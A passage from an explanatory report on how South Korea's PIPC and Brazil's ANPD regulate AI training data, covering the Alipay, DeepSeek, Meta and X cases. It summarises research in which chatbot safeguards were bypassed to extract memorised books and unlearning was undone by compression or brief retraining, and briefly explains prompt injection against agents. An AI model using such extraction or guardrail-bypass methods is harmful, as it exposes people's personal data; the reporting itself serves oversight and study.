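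Users later sued Scatter Lab, and in June 2025 a Seoul court awarded them up to 400,000 won each, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*. The court rejected the company's arguments that it had sufficiently disguised the data and that training a chatbot was exempt as scientific research. Scatter Lab has appealed. If all 600,000 users received the maximum, it would owe 240 billion won, more than 2,000 times the amount the PIPC imposed.

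### Does a trained model contain personal data?

The PIPC did not have to decide whether the model contained personal data, because it relied on how Alipay had built the model. In other cases, the answer determines what people can demand. Suppose Pelican, the hypothetical Toronto start-up, has trained its chatbot on the forum post that accuses a São Paulo landlord of keeping a deposit. If the model contains the landlord's name, he can ask Pelican to erase it from the model. If not, he can object only to the copy in the training data and to the chatbot's output about him.

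Regulators disagree on the answer. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in its discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that a language model stores no personal data, because training breaks text into fragments of words and keeps only the statistical relationships between them. On this view, a company may keep using an unlawfully trained model as long as the finished product follows the law. The European Data Protection Board disagreed in *Opinion 28/2024* (2024), saying that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting the data, deliberately or accidentally, is insignificant, and that authorities must check this case by case. In 2024, California extended its privacy law by statute to cover personal information in AI systems that can output it.

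Experiments support the Board's position more than Hamburg's. Carlini, Tramèr, Wallace and colleagues (2021) recovered names, phone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. But models memorise selectively. Cooper, Gokaslan, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found that a large model from Meta had memorised the first Harry Potter novel almost entirely, but not most of the other books they tested, in *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*. Famous books appear on the web many times, which makes them much easier to memorise than a single forum post.

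A model can also memorise only a limited amount of data. *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin, Guo and colleagues, 2025) estimates that GPT-style models can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter (parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up a model). If that figure holds for larger models than those tested, a model with 8 billion parameters could memorise about 3.6 gigabytes. A typical training set contains many terabytes of text, so most of it cannot be in the model word for word. But 3.6 gigabytes is enough for 100 million names with phone numbers.

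The landlord's post is therefore probably not in Pelican's model, but a politician's home address copied by hundreds of websites may well be. Whether Alipay's model contains customers' data depends on its design. A simple formula that weights each input might consist of a few dozen numbers, from which nobody could reconstruct one customer among 16 million. A model that scores people by comparing them with stored past customers would contain those customers' records.

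### Removing one person without destroying the model

Pelican could respond to the landlord's complaint with an output filter, which checks each answer and blocks any that mention him. A filter is cheap and takes effect within hours, but it leaves the model unchanged and may also block answers about other people with the same name. Determined users can often get around such safeguards. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, Ahmed, Cooper, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial chatbots. They recovered nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards, but only about 4% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which eventually refused to continue. Because filters vary greatly in strength, a regulator would have to test the particular product.

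The most reliable method is for Pelican to delete the post and train a new model from scratch. The new model cannot have memorised a post it never received, although it may still learn the same accusation from another website. Pelican could reduce the amount of retraining by planning ahead. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2021) proposed dividing the data into separate parts, training a small model on each and combining their answers. With 20 equal parts, Pelican would have to retrain only the model whose part contained the post, using 5% of the data. This suits a scoring model better than a chatbot, because a language model trained on a twentieth of the text is usually much weaker.

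Machine unlearning is usually a quicker process of adjusting the existing model until it behaves as if it had never been trained on the post. For example, engineers can partly reverse the training on that post to make the model less likely to reproduce it, while continuing to train on other text to preserve its general ability. Proving that the information has gone is difficult. Zhang, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that models treated with methods designed to preserve general ability still retained 21% of the targeted knowledge on average. When they compressed the models to 4-bit precision, a routine way to make them run on cheaper hardware, the figure rose to 83%.

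A little further training can also bring the knowledge back. Che, Casper, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, reversed the effects of leading unlearning methods within 16 training steps. They tested dangerous biology knowledge, but there is little reason to expect a phone number to be harder to recover. Lee, Foote, Infanger and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, had better results when they used the model, after unlearning, to train a partly scrambled copy of itself. On small language and arithmetic tasks, the copy resisted recovery as well as a fully retrained model did, but the method still took 60–80% as much computing as full retraining. The result may not hold for a commercial chatbot.

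An authority that accepts unlearning should therefore ask for more than a demonstration that the chatbot no longer names the landlord. It could require tests on the compressed version and after further training. Passing them would show only that certain attacks had failed, which is weaker assurance than retraining gives.

### From a scoring model to a general-purpose model

Deletion was fairly easy to justify against Alipay because the model had one purpose and Alipay had built it on data from one unlawful source. If Apple still wanted scores, Alipay could have built a replacement, probably at modest cost, from the data of customers who consented.

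A general-purpose model is far more expensive to replace. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024* estimated that the computing power alone for training GPT-4 cost $78 million. Thousands of businesses may depend on such a model, and most of its training data may be lawful. The developer may also have used it to train other models, so the regulator must decide whether to order the developer to delete those too. If the order covers only the original, the developer can keep much of the benefit in a smaller model trained on the original's answers.

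Deletion orders may also come too late. Kakao Pay first sent data for Alipay's model in 2018, and the deletion order came almost seven years later. Chatbot developers often replace their models within a year or two, so a developer may have already retired a model by the time a long investigation ends in an order to delete it.

If a developer has published a model's weights (its parameters), a deletion order cannot recall the copies others have downloaded. Scatter Lab created this problem on a small scale when it posted AI models on the code-sharing site GitHub from October 2019 to January 2021, together with 1,431 KakaoTalk messages that included names and locations. The PIPC could punish the release but had no practical way to find everyone who had downloaded the files. With a popular open model, a regulator could order the developer to remove the official download and could act against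 companies that run the model in its country. It could do little about copies on private computers, where users can also run the model without the developer's filters.

### Deterrence against proportionality

One argument for deletion is that fines have been small. Kakao Pay's fine came to about 148 won, or ten US cents, for each person whose data it had sent to Alipay. A company that expects to pay so little may reasonably build the model first and deal with the regulator later, especially if it can keep the model. Min argues that deletion changes this calculation because it removes the asset the developer hopes to profit from. It also gives developers a reason to record where their data came from, since a company that can trace and remove one unlawful dataset has a better chance of saving the rest. South Korea's higher fine ceilings weaken the argument somewhat, but only if the PIPC uses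 them.

The main objection is that the cost of deletion depends on how much the model cost to build, not on how serious the violation was. If a small lender and a large AI developer each misuse the same thousand customer records, the lender may lose a week's work and the developer may lose hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer's customers would lose a service although they had done nothing wrong, and the thousand people might gain nothing if the model had not memorised their records. The European Data Protection Board accepts that an authority may order a developer to erase a whole model, but only if erasing part of the data is impossible and the order is proportionate.

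Deterrence also depends on whether companies believe the threat. Few developers would expect a regulator to respond to one unlawful dataset by destroying a chatbot that millions of people use, so the threat of deletion may least deter the developers of the most expensive models. A more credible order would require the developer to delete the unlawful data immediately, filter the current model's answers, and train its next model without the data by a fixed date. Large developers train new models regularly, so this would cost them much less than destroying the current one. The regulator could then reserve immediate deletion for models that reveal personal data despite their filters and for models, like Alipay's, built almost entirely on data the company had no right to use.

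## How does South Korea's privacy commission supervise AI?

On 31 January 2025, nine days after ordering Alipay to destroy its scoring model, the PIPC wrote to another Chinese company, DeepSeek, to ask how it handled users' data. DeepSeek had launched its chatbot in South Korea on 15 January. The PIPC issued it recommendations rather than a binding order like the one Alipay received. DeepSeek withdrew its app from the Korean app stores at the PIPC's suggestion and restored it 72 days later.

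### The DeepSeek case

| Date in 2025 | Step | Order or voluntary? |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January | DeepSeek launches in South Korea | DeepSeek's decision |
| 31 January | PIPC sends its questions | Inquiry, with no finding yet |
| 15 February | New downloads stop at 6 p.m. | Voluntary, on the PIPC's recommendation |
| 17 March | DeepSeek lets users opt out of AI training | Voluntary, after the PIPC raised the problem |
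| 28 March | DeepSeek submits a new privacy policy | Voluntary, at the PIPC's urging |
| 10 April | DeepSeek stops sending users' prompts to Volcano Engine | Voluntary, after the PIPC intervened |
| 24 April | PIPC announces findings and recommendations | Partly binding if DeepSeek accepts |
| 28 April | Downloads resume | DeepSeek's decision |
| 27 November | PIPC issues its last finding | Case closed |

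The PIPC also analysed the DeepSeek app itself and found it silently contacting servers of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, according to IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*. Asia Business Daily's *Temporarily Suspended from 6 p.m. on the 15th* reports that the commission expected repairs to take a long time, so it recommended that DeepSeek suspend the service before fixing it.

The PIPC "recommended" the suspension and DeepSeek "accepted", according to a PIPC statement that AFP reported in Fortune's *China's DeepSeek is no longer on South Korea's app stores* (2025). Some accounts call the suspension a ban, including Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission adopted an order temporarily banning DeepSeek*. But PIPA allows a suspension order only after a violation, and in February the PIPC was still examining whether there had been one. DeepSeek could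 have refused, although it would have risked a full investigation and a fine. Nam Seok, the PIPC's head of investigations, knew of no other country where the company had suspended its service voluntarily, according to Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information*.

The suspension stopped new downloads, but the app still worked for people who already had it, and anyone could use DeepSeek's website, according to ThaiCERT's *South Korea Temporarily Suspends DeepSeek App Downloads Over Data Protection Concerns* (2025). The PIPC advised existing users not to type personal information into the chat. DeepSeek kept sending prompts to Volcano Engine for 54 days after new downloads stopped.

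The PIPC found in April that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States without informing the users or obtaining their consent. Nam pointed out that ChatGPT also sends data abroad, so the violation was doing so without notice or consent. One recipient, Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance, had received the full text of users' prompts. DeepSeek replied that Volcano was legally separate from ByteDance and that the transfers were needed to improve security and the app's interface. The PIPC answered that neither purpose required whole prompts, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025).

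The commission also found that DeepSeek had trained its AI on users' prompts without letting them refuse, and that its privacy policy existed only in Chinese and English and did not explain how the company deleted data. DeepSeek said it did not collect data from children under 14, but it had no way of checking ages (RFA, *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas*, 2025). The policy also said that the company recorded the rhythm of users' typing, which caused widely reported concern, but DeepSeek told the PIPC that it had never done so and had written the clause while still designing the service.

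The PIPC's recommendations to DeepSeek differed in legal weight. In the corrective recommendations, the PIPC told DeepSeek to find a legal basis for its transfers, delete the prompts it had already sent to Volcano, and publish its policy in Korean. If DeepSeek accepted these, they would become a corrective order, and it would have to report its progress within 60 days. The rest was advice to delete children's data, improve security, designate a proper local representative, and keep web pages that expose phone or bank account numbers out of its training data. Korea JoongAng Daily lists no fine among the measures.

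Nam had said that DeepSeek could decide for itself whether to return once it had accepted and implemented the corrective recommendations, according to Asia Business Daily. DeepSeek reopened downloads four days after the announcement, with a Korean policy that gave the number and location of the foreign recipients and let users refuse the transfers. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* describes this as partial acceptance. An official told the paper that the PIPC could not yet confirm that DeepSeek had deleted the old prompts, because it had not received the documents.

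The commission promised at least two follow-up reviews. Digital Policy Alert marks the case as concluded on 27 November 2025, with a finding that refers to "voluntary suspension and corrective implementation". The commission issued that finding during the final round of a competition for the best examples of "proactive administration". The finding shows that the commission considered the case a success, but it is weak evidence that anyone checked Volcano's servers.

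Negotiation got DeepSeek users an opt-out two months after the launch, whereas the Alipay case took years. But negotiation relied on DeepSeek's cooperation and gave the PIPC no way to stop the transfers on the day it discovered them.

### Inspections, reviews and letters

The PIPC put DeepSeek through what it calls a preliminary inspection. It also offers several services that developers can request. Many of these date from an August 2023 policy in which the PIPC promised data-handling principles for each stage of AI development, quick legal interpretations and consulting. According to Shin & Kim, the commission preferred broad principles to detailed rules because AI changes so quickly. It also planned a dedicated AI privacy team to answer developers' questions.

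Inspections are the tool companies welcome least, because the PIPC chooses which companies to inspect. Its plan for 2024 covered AI, smart cars and "super apps", which combine services such as messaging and payments, according to Smart City Korea's *Personal Information Commission announces major policy implementation plan for 2024*. In July 2026 it added AI agents and cloud collaboration tools. The PIPC gives an inspected developer a list of faults and some time to fix them. DeepSeek fixed several problems before the PIPC announced its findings, so the commission could publish those faults and their fixes together.

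A prior adequacy review suits a product that has not yet launched. The company shows the PIPC its plans, and they work out together how the product can comply. If the company builds what they agreed, it can expect the PIPC not to penalise it for the design later. But the company must reveal an unfinished product to the body that may one day investigate it.

A no-action letter is narrower in scope than an adequacy review. Suppose Pelican, the hypothetical start-up, wants to keep users' voice recordings for 30 days to fix errors in its speech feature. It could ask for a letter covering only that practice. In an adequacy review, the PIPC might look at the whole feature and suggest that Pelican process the recordings on users' phones instead. Neither would stop users from suing, as Scatter Lab's users did, and a judge could disagree with the commission.

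The PIPC told President Lee Jae-myung in July 2026 that it would combine these services into a single support scheme and match each company with the most suitable service, ZDNet Korea reported. That should help small developers, who may not know whether they need a letter, a review or an official interpretation of the law.

Most developers will first encounter the commission (PIPC) through its guidance. The PIPC published a guide to generative AI on 6 August 2025, which Shin & Kim summarise. It covers four stages of a system's life: setting its purpose, choosing a strategy, training and development, and deployment and management. The most useful part for Pelican concerns training on public personal data. The guide points to legitimate interests as the legal basis, so Pelican would know which ground the PIPC would consider, though it would still have to pass the Korean balancing test.

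The PIPC's guide also tells developers to define their system's intended use and identify foreseeable misuse before they start, as safety engineers do for cars and medical devices. This is meant to limit risks to personal data, but a developer who does it carefully will probably find other dangers too.

### Training on original data

Some AI projects won't work if the developer masks personal details in the data. ZDNet Korea explains that a self-driving car has to learn from people's posture and small movements as well as the shapes of vehicles. If the developer blurs every face in the training video, the car may not learn to tell whether a pedestrian has noticed it.

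Until now, South Korea has handled such projects through a regulatory sandbox, which exempts a company from particular rules for two years, or four at most. *AI, 안전 검증하면서 혁신으로 나아가야* (권, 2026), a patent attorney's column, describes several recent exemptions. In May 2026 the science ministry let a project record video in a trauma unit, where many patients are unconscious, provided it obtained consent afterwards and obscured patients' identities. On the same day, the ministry allowed a delivery-robot project to use original street video.

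The special rule on original data makes this kind of exception permanent and gives the decision to the PIPC. The commission had proposed such a rule in its plan for 2025, according to Shin & Kim. Two members of parliament, one from each main party, introduced bills in January and March 2025. The National Policy Committee merged the bills and approved the result on 14 May 2026, the Legislation and Judiciary Committee cleared it on 29 July, and the full parliament passed it on 20 August. The rule takes effect on 9 March 2027.

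A developer must meet all of the rule's conditions. The PIPC's English press release joins two of them with "or", which makes the rule look much looser than it is. According to Shin & Kim's account of the committee's text, the developer must have collected the data lawfully, anonymised or pseudonymised data must be inadequate for the project, and proper safeguards must be in place. The project must also serve the public interest, benefit society or protect people's interests, with a very low risk of unfairly harming anyone's rights.

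Consider a bank that wants to train a detector of voice phishing, in which criminals telephone people and pose as officials, on recordings of its customers' calls. The procedure has four steps:

1. The bank applies to the PIPC. It explains, for example, that disguising the voices would remove the features the detector has to learn.
2. An on-site inspection and an assessment of the risks follow. If the recordings contain sensitive data or resident registration numbers, the bank will probably have to assess the risks itself and submit the results.
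3. An expert committee and then the PIPC consider the application. The commission has 30 days to decide on a new type of project and 15 days if it has already dealt with a similar one. It can attach conditions, and it must publish the bank's name, the main details and a summary of any risk assessment.
4. The PIPC monitors the project. It must restrict all processing if the bank lied in its application or broke a condition, if it did not start within six months without a good reason, or if the project can clearly no longer achieve its purpose.

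Approval also exempts the bank, within the approved use, from several ordinary rules, including the limits on using data for a new purpose, the special restrictions on sensitive data, and the duty to tell people where it obtained their data. A customer might have to read the bank's privacy policy or the PIPC's website to learn that the bank had trained a model on her calls.

The details depend on an enforcement decree, which the PIPC published in draft on 23 November 2026. According to the newspaper Segye Ilbo (2026), developers would have to name a responsible person and destroy the data once they no longer needed them; for high-risk projects, they would also have to assess the dangers beforehand and strictly control who could see the data. The PIPC's conditions may also need to deal with anything the model has memorised.

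Min, in *Trusting the regulator, not the rules*, objects that the amendment moves the decision from the law to the regulator, and asks who will supervise the regulator. The objection has force because "social interests" could describe almost any useful product, and 30 days is a short time to judge an unfamiliar one. The people whose data is used also have no part in the application. 권 makes the same point about the sandbox, arguing that the patients, pedestrians and callers never applied to join an experiment.

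However, the previous arrangement was not much stricter. Companies could already obtain exemptions under laws meant to promote industry, and the PIPC argues that those laws did not protect people well enough. Under the new rule, a privacy regulator will see the project before training starts and can refuse it, which is better than objecting after the developer has spent its money. How well the rule works will depend largely on how specific the published summaries are. If outsiders read only that a bank "uses voice data to prevent fraud", they cannot check whether pseudonymised recordings would have been enough.

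### Emergency orders

The pending bill would let the PIPC issue emergency protective orders before confirming a violation, which would fill the gap that the DeepSeek case exposed. It would also let the PIPC order companies to preserve evidence, and let it charge them a recurring penalty for refusing to cooperate with an investigation.

A member of parliament introduced the bill in February 2026. It went to the National Policy Committee and has not passed. According to ZDNet Korea, the PIPC's chair, Song Kyung-hee, still described stronger investigative powers as a plan when she spoke to parliament on 13 October. Two weeks later, Newspim found that many of the bills parties had introduced in response to recent data leaks remained in committee. The Korea Herald's *Penalties for obstructing personal data breach probes, stronger sanctions for collusion* (2026) describes a separate pending bill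 on penalties for obstructing investigations of data leaks.

With this power, the PIPC might have ordered DeepSeek in February 2025 to stop sending prompts to Volcano while leaving the rest of the chatbot running. That would have protected existing users better than suspending downloads did, and disrupted DeepSeek's business less. But the commission could sometimes stop a lawful practice, and courts can take a long time to decide whether a practice is lawful, as in the Kakao Pay case, which is still under appeal. A company that wins two years later may already have lost its customers, so an emergency order should be narrow, expire quickly and allow an immediate appeal to a court.

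### AI agents

An AI agent uses other software and services to carry out tasks for a user, which makes it hard to say who is responsible for the data. For example, a woman might ask an agent to book a dental appointment. One company trained the model, another sells the agent, and a third runs the booking tool. If the agent sends her medical history to the wrong clinic, each company can plausibly say that one of the others was the controller.

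In July and August 2026, a working group of the PIPC's AI privacy council, which brings together officials, academics, companies, lawyers and civic groups, interviewed 15 organisations that develop or use AI. Kim Byoung-pil, a professor at the Korean university KAIST, presented the results on 23 September. The organisations were asked where they were unsure how the rules applied, and could give more than one answer. The most common answer, given by eight, was the roles and responsibilities of the companies involved. Seven named how much of a user's authority an AI agent may receive. Six were unsure for what purposes they could use information that an agent creates or combines, and six were unsure how long they could keep its conversation logs and long-term memory (최, 2026, *AI가 '알아서' 일하는 에이전틱 AI 시대*).

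The interviews also showed that, in the absence of rules, companies generally require a person to approve payments, changes to personal data, transfers to outsiders and changes to the agent's own permissions. Some use a separate access-control system, rather than the model, to decide what data the model may see. This is a sensible precaution against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent reads, because the model cannot open files the system has locked even if it follows those instructions. ZDNet Korea reported that the organisations named prompt injection and excessive permissions among the main risks.

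Fifteen organisations are too few to represent the industry, and they described their own precautions, so the survey is more useful as a list of questions for the PIPC. The commission plans to answer them in a handbook on agents and personal data, promised for the end of 2026. Kim wants the handbook to specify which tasks an agent may complete without human approval, when companies must delete its memory, and how they should divide responsibility. He also advises against uniform rules, because an agent that searches a company's manuals needs less supervision than one that can spend money.

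If the PIPC follows that advice, it will write rules about how agents behave. Requiring a person to approve each payment protects the user's bank details, and it also prevents an agent from emptying the account by mistake. The commission's authority would still depend on personal data, so it would have no obvious reason to consider whether a person should have to approve an agent's decision to delete a factory's control software.

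### Restricting AI or enabling it

The PIPC openly combines support for AI developers with enforcement. In the same October speech, Song promised that the special rule would remove obstacles for AI developers and that the commission would make good use of its higher fines.

The restrictions fall mainly on how companies handle data. ZDNet Korea's headlines from the summer of 2026 include a 10.3 billion won penalty for TikTok, over data about people's behaviour on other companies' services, and a 12.8 billion won penalty for GS Retail, after a leak that affected 1.66 million people. Neither penalty concerned developing an AI model. Alipay did lose a model, but the PIPC let DeepSeek keep its chatbot on the market once it had changed its data practices. The PIPC's recommendations to DeepSeek did not cover what the chatbot would tell people.

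The commission is an obstacle mostly for developers who cannot explain where their data came from or where it goes. A Korean company with a lawful archive and a project of public value will soon have a way to use data that previously required fresh consent.

Combining the two roles lets a regulator learn how products work by reviewing them before launch, and companies are more willing to talk to an authority that can also approve their projects. But the PIPC has publicly tied AI development to national competitiveness, so it has a stake in the success of projects it may have to refuse. Its first decisions under the special rule, which cannot come before March 2027, will show how often it refuses them.

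## How did Brazil's agency come to halt AI training, and what followed?

Brazil's ANPD already has the kind of emergency power that South Korea's PIPC is still waiting for parliament to grant. On 2 July 2024, six days after Meta's new privacy policy took effect, the ANPD ordered the company to stop training generative AI on personal data from Brazil. The agency had not yet decided whether the training was illegal. The suspension ended after 59 days, once Meta had promised clearer notices, an easier way to object and no training on minors' data.

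### Meta's new privacy policy

On 4 June 2024 Meta told users in the EU and the UK, by email and in its apps, that from 26 June it would train AI on their public Facebook and Instagram data. The Austrian privacy group noyb complained to 11 European authorities, according to a complaint that the Brazilian consumer group Idec (2024) filed with the ANPD on 26 June. Meta paused the plan in Europe after Ireland's authority objected, according to the news site Verdict. Meta went ahead with it in Brazil, where Facebook has 102 million active users.

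Accounts differ on who started the Brazilian case. Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil* describes an inquiry that the ANPD opened on its own initiative. Idec maintains that its complaint led to the order. ANPD (2025) records this claim in a technical note but does not settle it. Idec probably had some influence, since the order came within a week. Its complaint also described the notices Meta had sent to Europeans, and the ANPD later compared those notices with what Brazilians had received.

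### The order of 2 July

The ANPD's board adopted an opinion by one of its directors, Miriam Wimmer. Meta was relying on legitimate interests, a legal basis that does not require consent, but Wimmer saw "strong indications" that it did not apply. Data Privacy Brasil's *Decisao da ANPD sobre IA generativa* (2024) quotes this part of her opinion with approval.

Her first reason was that posts, photos and videos can reveal a person's politics, religion or sex life. These are sensitive data, and the LGPD does not allow legitimate interests as a legal basis for processing them. Taken literally, this reasoning would rule out almost any training on social media data.

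Her second reason applied to ordinary posts too. Under the LGPD, a company relying on legitimate interests must respect people's reasonable expectations. Meta's users had posted to keep in touch with friends and family, some long before the company announced its AI plans. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the decision did not consider whether the answer would be different for posts taken from other websites, so it gave little guidance to companies that scrape the web.

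Even with a valid legal basis, Meta would have had to tell people what it was doing. Europeans had received emails and app notifications, but Brazilians could learn of the change only by visiting Meta's privacy pages. People without an account, who might be mentioned in other users' posts, were even less likely to find out.

Brazilians who did find out had to go through eight steps to reach the objection form. The ANPD compared this with its published guidance on cookies, where it asks companies for simple, intuitive controls. It also noted that it had advised Meta in 2021 to bring its privacy policy into line with the LGPD.

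The ANPD did not rule out relying on legitimate interests to process children's data, but it said a company doing so must document what it considers to be in the children's best interest and how it weighed that against its own interests. Meta's policy did not explain how AI training would benefit children or what Meta would do to reduce the risks to them.

The ANPD said it acted before finishing its inquiry because of an "imminent risk of serious and irreparable or difficult-to-repair damage", in the Associated Press translation published by Fortune (2024). The concern was reasonable because removing someone's data from a finished model is difficult. The penalty for disobeying was R$50,000 a day, or about $9,000. Ignoring the order for all 59 days would have cost Meta R$2.95 million, roughly $530,000, very little for a company of its size. Meta had better reasons to cooperate. The inquiry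 could still lead to larger penalties, and Brazil was WhatsApp's second-largest market after India, according to Cyprus Mail's *Meta decides to suspend its generative AI tools in Brazil* (2024).

### Meta asks the ANPD to reconsider

Meta asked the ANPD to lift the suspension or at least give it more time. On 10 July the board refused to lift it, following an opinion by another director, Joacil Rael. Meta had described planned improvements but had not given dates for them or shown that any were in place. Rael wanted a work plan with a timetable.

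The ANPD's board gave Meta five more working days because it accepted that the company could not technically confirm a complete halt within the first five. The extension shows how little the ANPD could check for itself, since it relied on Meta to report whether the training had stopped.

Meta also suspended some AI features already running in Brazil, including a tool for making WhatsApp stickers, while it dealt with what it said were the ANPD's questions. The ANPD had prohibited only the training, so this was Meta's own decision. Meta may have been cautious, or it may have wanted Brazilians to notice what they were losing because of the dispute.

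Verdict reported that Meta had also withdrawn its AI assistant, but according to Meta (2024), the assistant did not launch in Brazil until 9 October. On 23 July, three weeks into the suspension, Meta added Portuguese to the assistant and launched it in Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador, Mexico and Peru. The order may have delayed the Brazilian launch, but it did not stop Meta from building a chatbot that worked in Portuguese.

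### The compliance plan of 30 August

The ANPD lifted the suspension on 30 August, except for data about people under 18. Meta began notifying Brazilians on 3 September but would not say whether the withdrawn features would return, according to Cyprus Mail's *Meta to inform Brazilians how it uses their personal data* (2024).

| | Policy of 26 June 2024 | Terms accepted on 30 August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
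| Notice | Update on Meta's privacy pages | Email and app notification at least 30 days before training, plus clearer banners and privacy notice |
| Objecting | Form behind eight steps | Direct link to the form, for users and non-users |
| Adults' public posts | Used unless the person objects | Used unless the person objects |
| Minors' data | No specific safeguards | Not used for training |
| Legal basis | Legitimate interests | Legitimate interests, with the ANPD's ruling still to come |

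The plan's clearest benefits were better notice and more choice. Brazilians now received the kind of warning Europeans had received in June, and people without an account could object too. But many people ignore emails about privacy policies, and anyone who ignored this one stayed in the training data.

The plan did less to change the AI system itself. Meta agreed to pseudonymise data in the first phase of training and to guard against re-identification. Both steps should make the model less likely to reveal personal details, if Meta carried them out well. The most definite change to the training data was the exclusion of minors' data, although its extent is unclear. Digital Policy Alert describes Meta's promise as covering minors' accounts. If it covers only those, Meta could still use a photograph of a toddler from her father's public page.

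The ANPD did not publicly require any test of what Meta's models would generate or reveal. It also left open whether Meta had already trained on Brazilian data before the order and, if so, what should happen to that data. Meta did not have to delete a model, unlike Alipay in South Korea five months later.

Brazilian lawyers nevertheless treated the case as a landmark. The legal publication Migalhas called Wimmer's opinion paradigmatic, and *A ANPD e a Governança em Rede* (Tonin, Cella and Stafforti, 2024) used the dispute as a case study. The case deserves that status because it showed that a regulator outside Europe could make one of the world's largest AI developers stop and negotiate. It is much weaker as a legal precedent, because the ANPD allowed the training to resume without deciding whether legitimate interests could justify it.

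### The order to X

The social network X had been under investigation since July 2024 over its own AI training, according to Agência Brasil (2024). Its new terms, effective from 15 November, let it train its chatbot Grok on users' posts. On 13 December the ANPD ordered X to stop using data from people under 18 within five days. X also had to switch off the setting that shared minors' data for training, according to MLex's *Brazil's ANPD orders X to stop processing minors' data* (2024).

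The ANPD gave X ten working days to correct its paperwork. It told X to remove the wording in its terms that allowed it to use data "for any purpose", because the LGPD requires a specific purpose. X had written a legitimate-interests test and an impact report, but both referred to the EU, the UK and European Free Trade Association members, according to Digital Policy Alert. The ANPD asked X to show that they also applied to Brazil or to write new ones.

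The order also excluded private accounts and private messages from training, according to Brownpipe, whose summary ChatGPT drafted and a person reviewed. Other reports on the order do not mention this exclusion, so it should be checked against the decision itself. Brownpipe also says X could prove it had stopped using minors' data with either technical evidence or a declaration signed by its legal representatives. A declaration makes someone accountable if it proves false, but it does not let the ANPD see what is in the training data.

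Unlike Meta, X never had to stop training on adults' public posts. By December the ANPD could use Meta's compliance plan as a model and demand similar protections from X without first halting all training. European law also helped the ANPD in both cases. Meta had already written notices for Europeans and X had already assessed the risks to them, so neither company could easily argue that doing the same for Brazilians was impossible.

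### Paying people for iris scans

The ANPD's next major order concerned a company that was collecting data because of AI. Tools for Humanity, co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, scans people's irises to give them a digital identity, World ID, that proves they are human rather than a bot. The company paid people in Brazil in cryptocurrency for the scans, and on 24 January 2025 the ANPD ordered it to stop offering cryptocurrency or any other payment for them.

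An iris scan is biometric data, which the LGPD treats as sensitive, so the company needed people's freely given consent. The ANPD reasoned that paying people for scans could distort their choice, especially if they were poor. It was also concerned that people could not have their biometric data deleted or effectively withdraw their consent.

The order still allowed people to volunteer for iris scans without payment, though far fewer were likely to do so. As in the other two cases, the ANPD used a provisional order to stop the part of a business that it considered most dangerous to people with little power to protect themselves. These were mainly children in the Meta and X cases and people short of money in the Tools for Humanity case.

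This approach is fast and relatively cheap for the regulator, and it usually leaves the company with a product it can still sell, but it can leave difficult legal questions open for years. The main Meta inquiry was still open in 2025, when Idec and Instituto Alana, a children's rights group, were asking to take part. The ANPD responded by drafting general rules for such requests. Under the draft, an outside group could normally make one submission and see only public documents, so it would have trouble checking whether a company had kept its promises.

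Meanwhile, developers have to work from the provisional decisions. A cautious company planning to train on Brazilians' posts would give 30 days' notice, offer a simple way to object and leave out minors' data. No law lists these steps for AI training, and no final ruling has confirmed that they are enough.

The ANPD can also end a case with a large fine. On 25 August 2026 it fined TikTok R$153.7 million for failing to protect the data of children and adolescents, and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, agreed to a compliance plan, according to ANPD (2026). The daily fines threatened in the 2024 order against Meta would have taken more than eight years to reach that amount.

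### From authority to agency

By then the ANPD had become a regulatory agency. Provisional Measure 1.317 of 2025, a presidential decree that needs Congress's approval to remain in force, made the change, and Congress made it permanent in Law 15.352 of 25 February 2026. The National Data Protection Authority kept its initials but became the National Data Protection Agency, with autonomy over its decisions, administration and finances, according to the ANPD.

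The children's online safety law, known as ECA Digital (Law 15.211 of 2025), changed the ANPD's work more. The agency now supervises how online services manage risks to minors, moderate content, handle reports of harmful material and choose their default settings. The ANPD says the obligations it monitors include a duty of care, and that its monitoring also covers app stores and AI-based online services. It has already cited ECA Digital alongside the LGPD in a joint recommendation to X about Grok.

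This partly fills a gap in privacy law. If a chatbot gives a 14-year-old dangerous dieting advice, the ANPD can now ask whether the service took proper care to protect minors, regardless of what data the chatbot used. The law does not protect adults who receive the same advice.

The agency is also trying to build the technical knowledge it lacked in the Meta case. In September 2026 it revealed that it was setting up an AI centre, which its innovation laboratory is building (Lobato, 2026, *ANPD terá centro de IA e reforça estrutura para fiscalizar novas tecnologias*). Lucas Anjos, who heads the department responsible, said the centre would provide computing infrastructure and specialist training for staff, so that the agency could analyse AI within its existing duties. He said the agency needed this regardless of the AI bills in Congress.

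With such a centre, the ANPD could test whether a model reveals personal details instead of accepting a company's description of its safeguards. It would still need access to the model and enough specialists to examine it. The agency's future role is also uncertain. Machado da Costa (2026) reports in *Setor de tecnologia teme esvaziamento da ANPD na regulação das big techs* that technology companies fear a new Justice Ministry initiative will weaken the ANPD's part in regulating platforms.

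### Discord and "reasonable measures"

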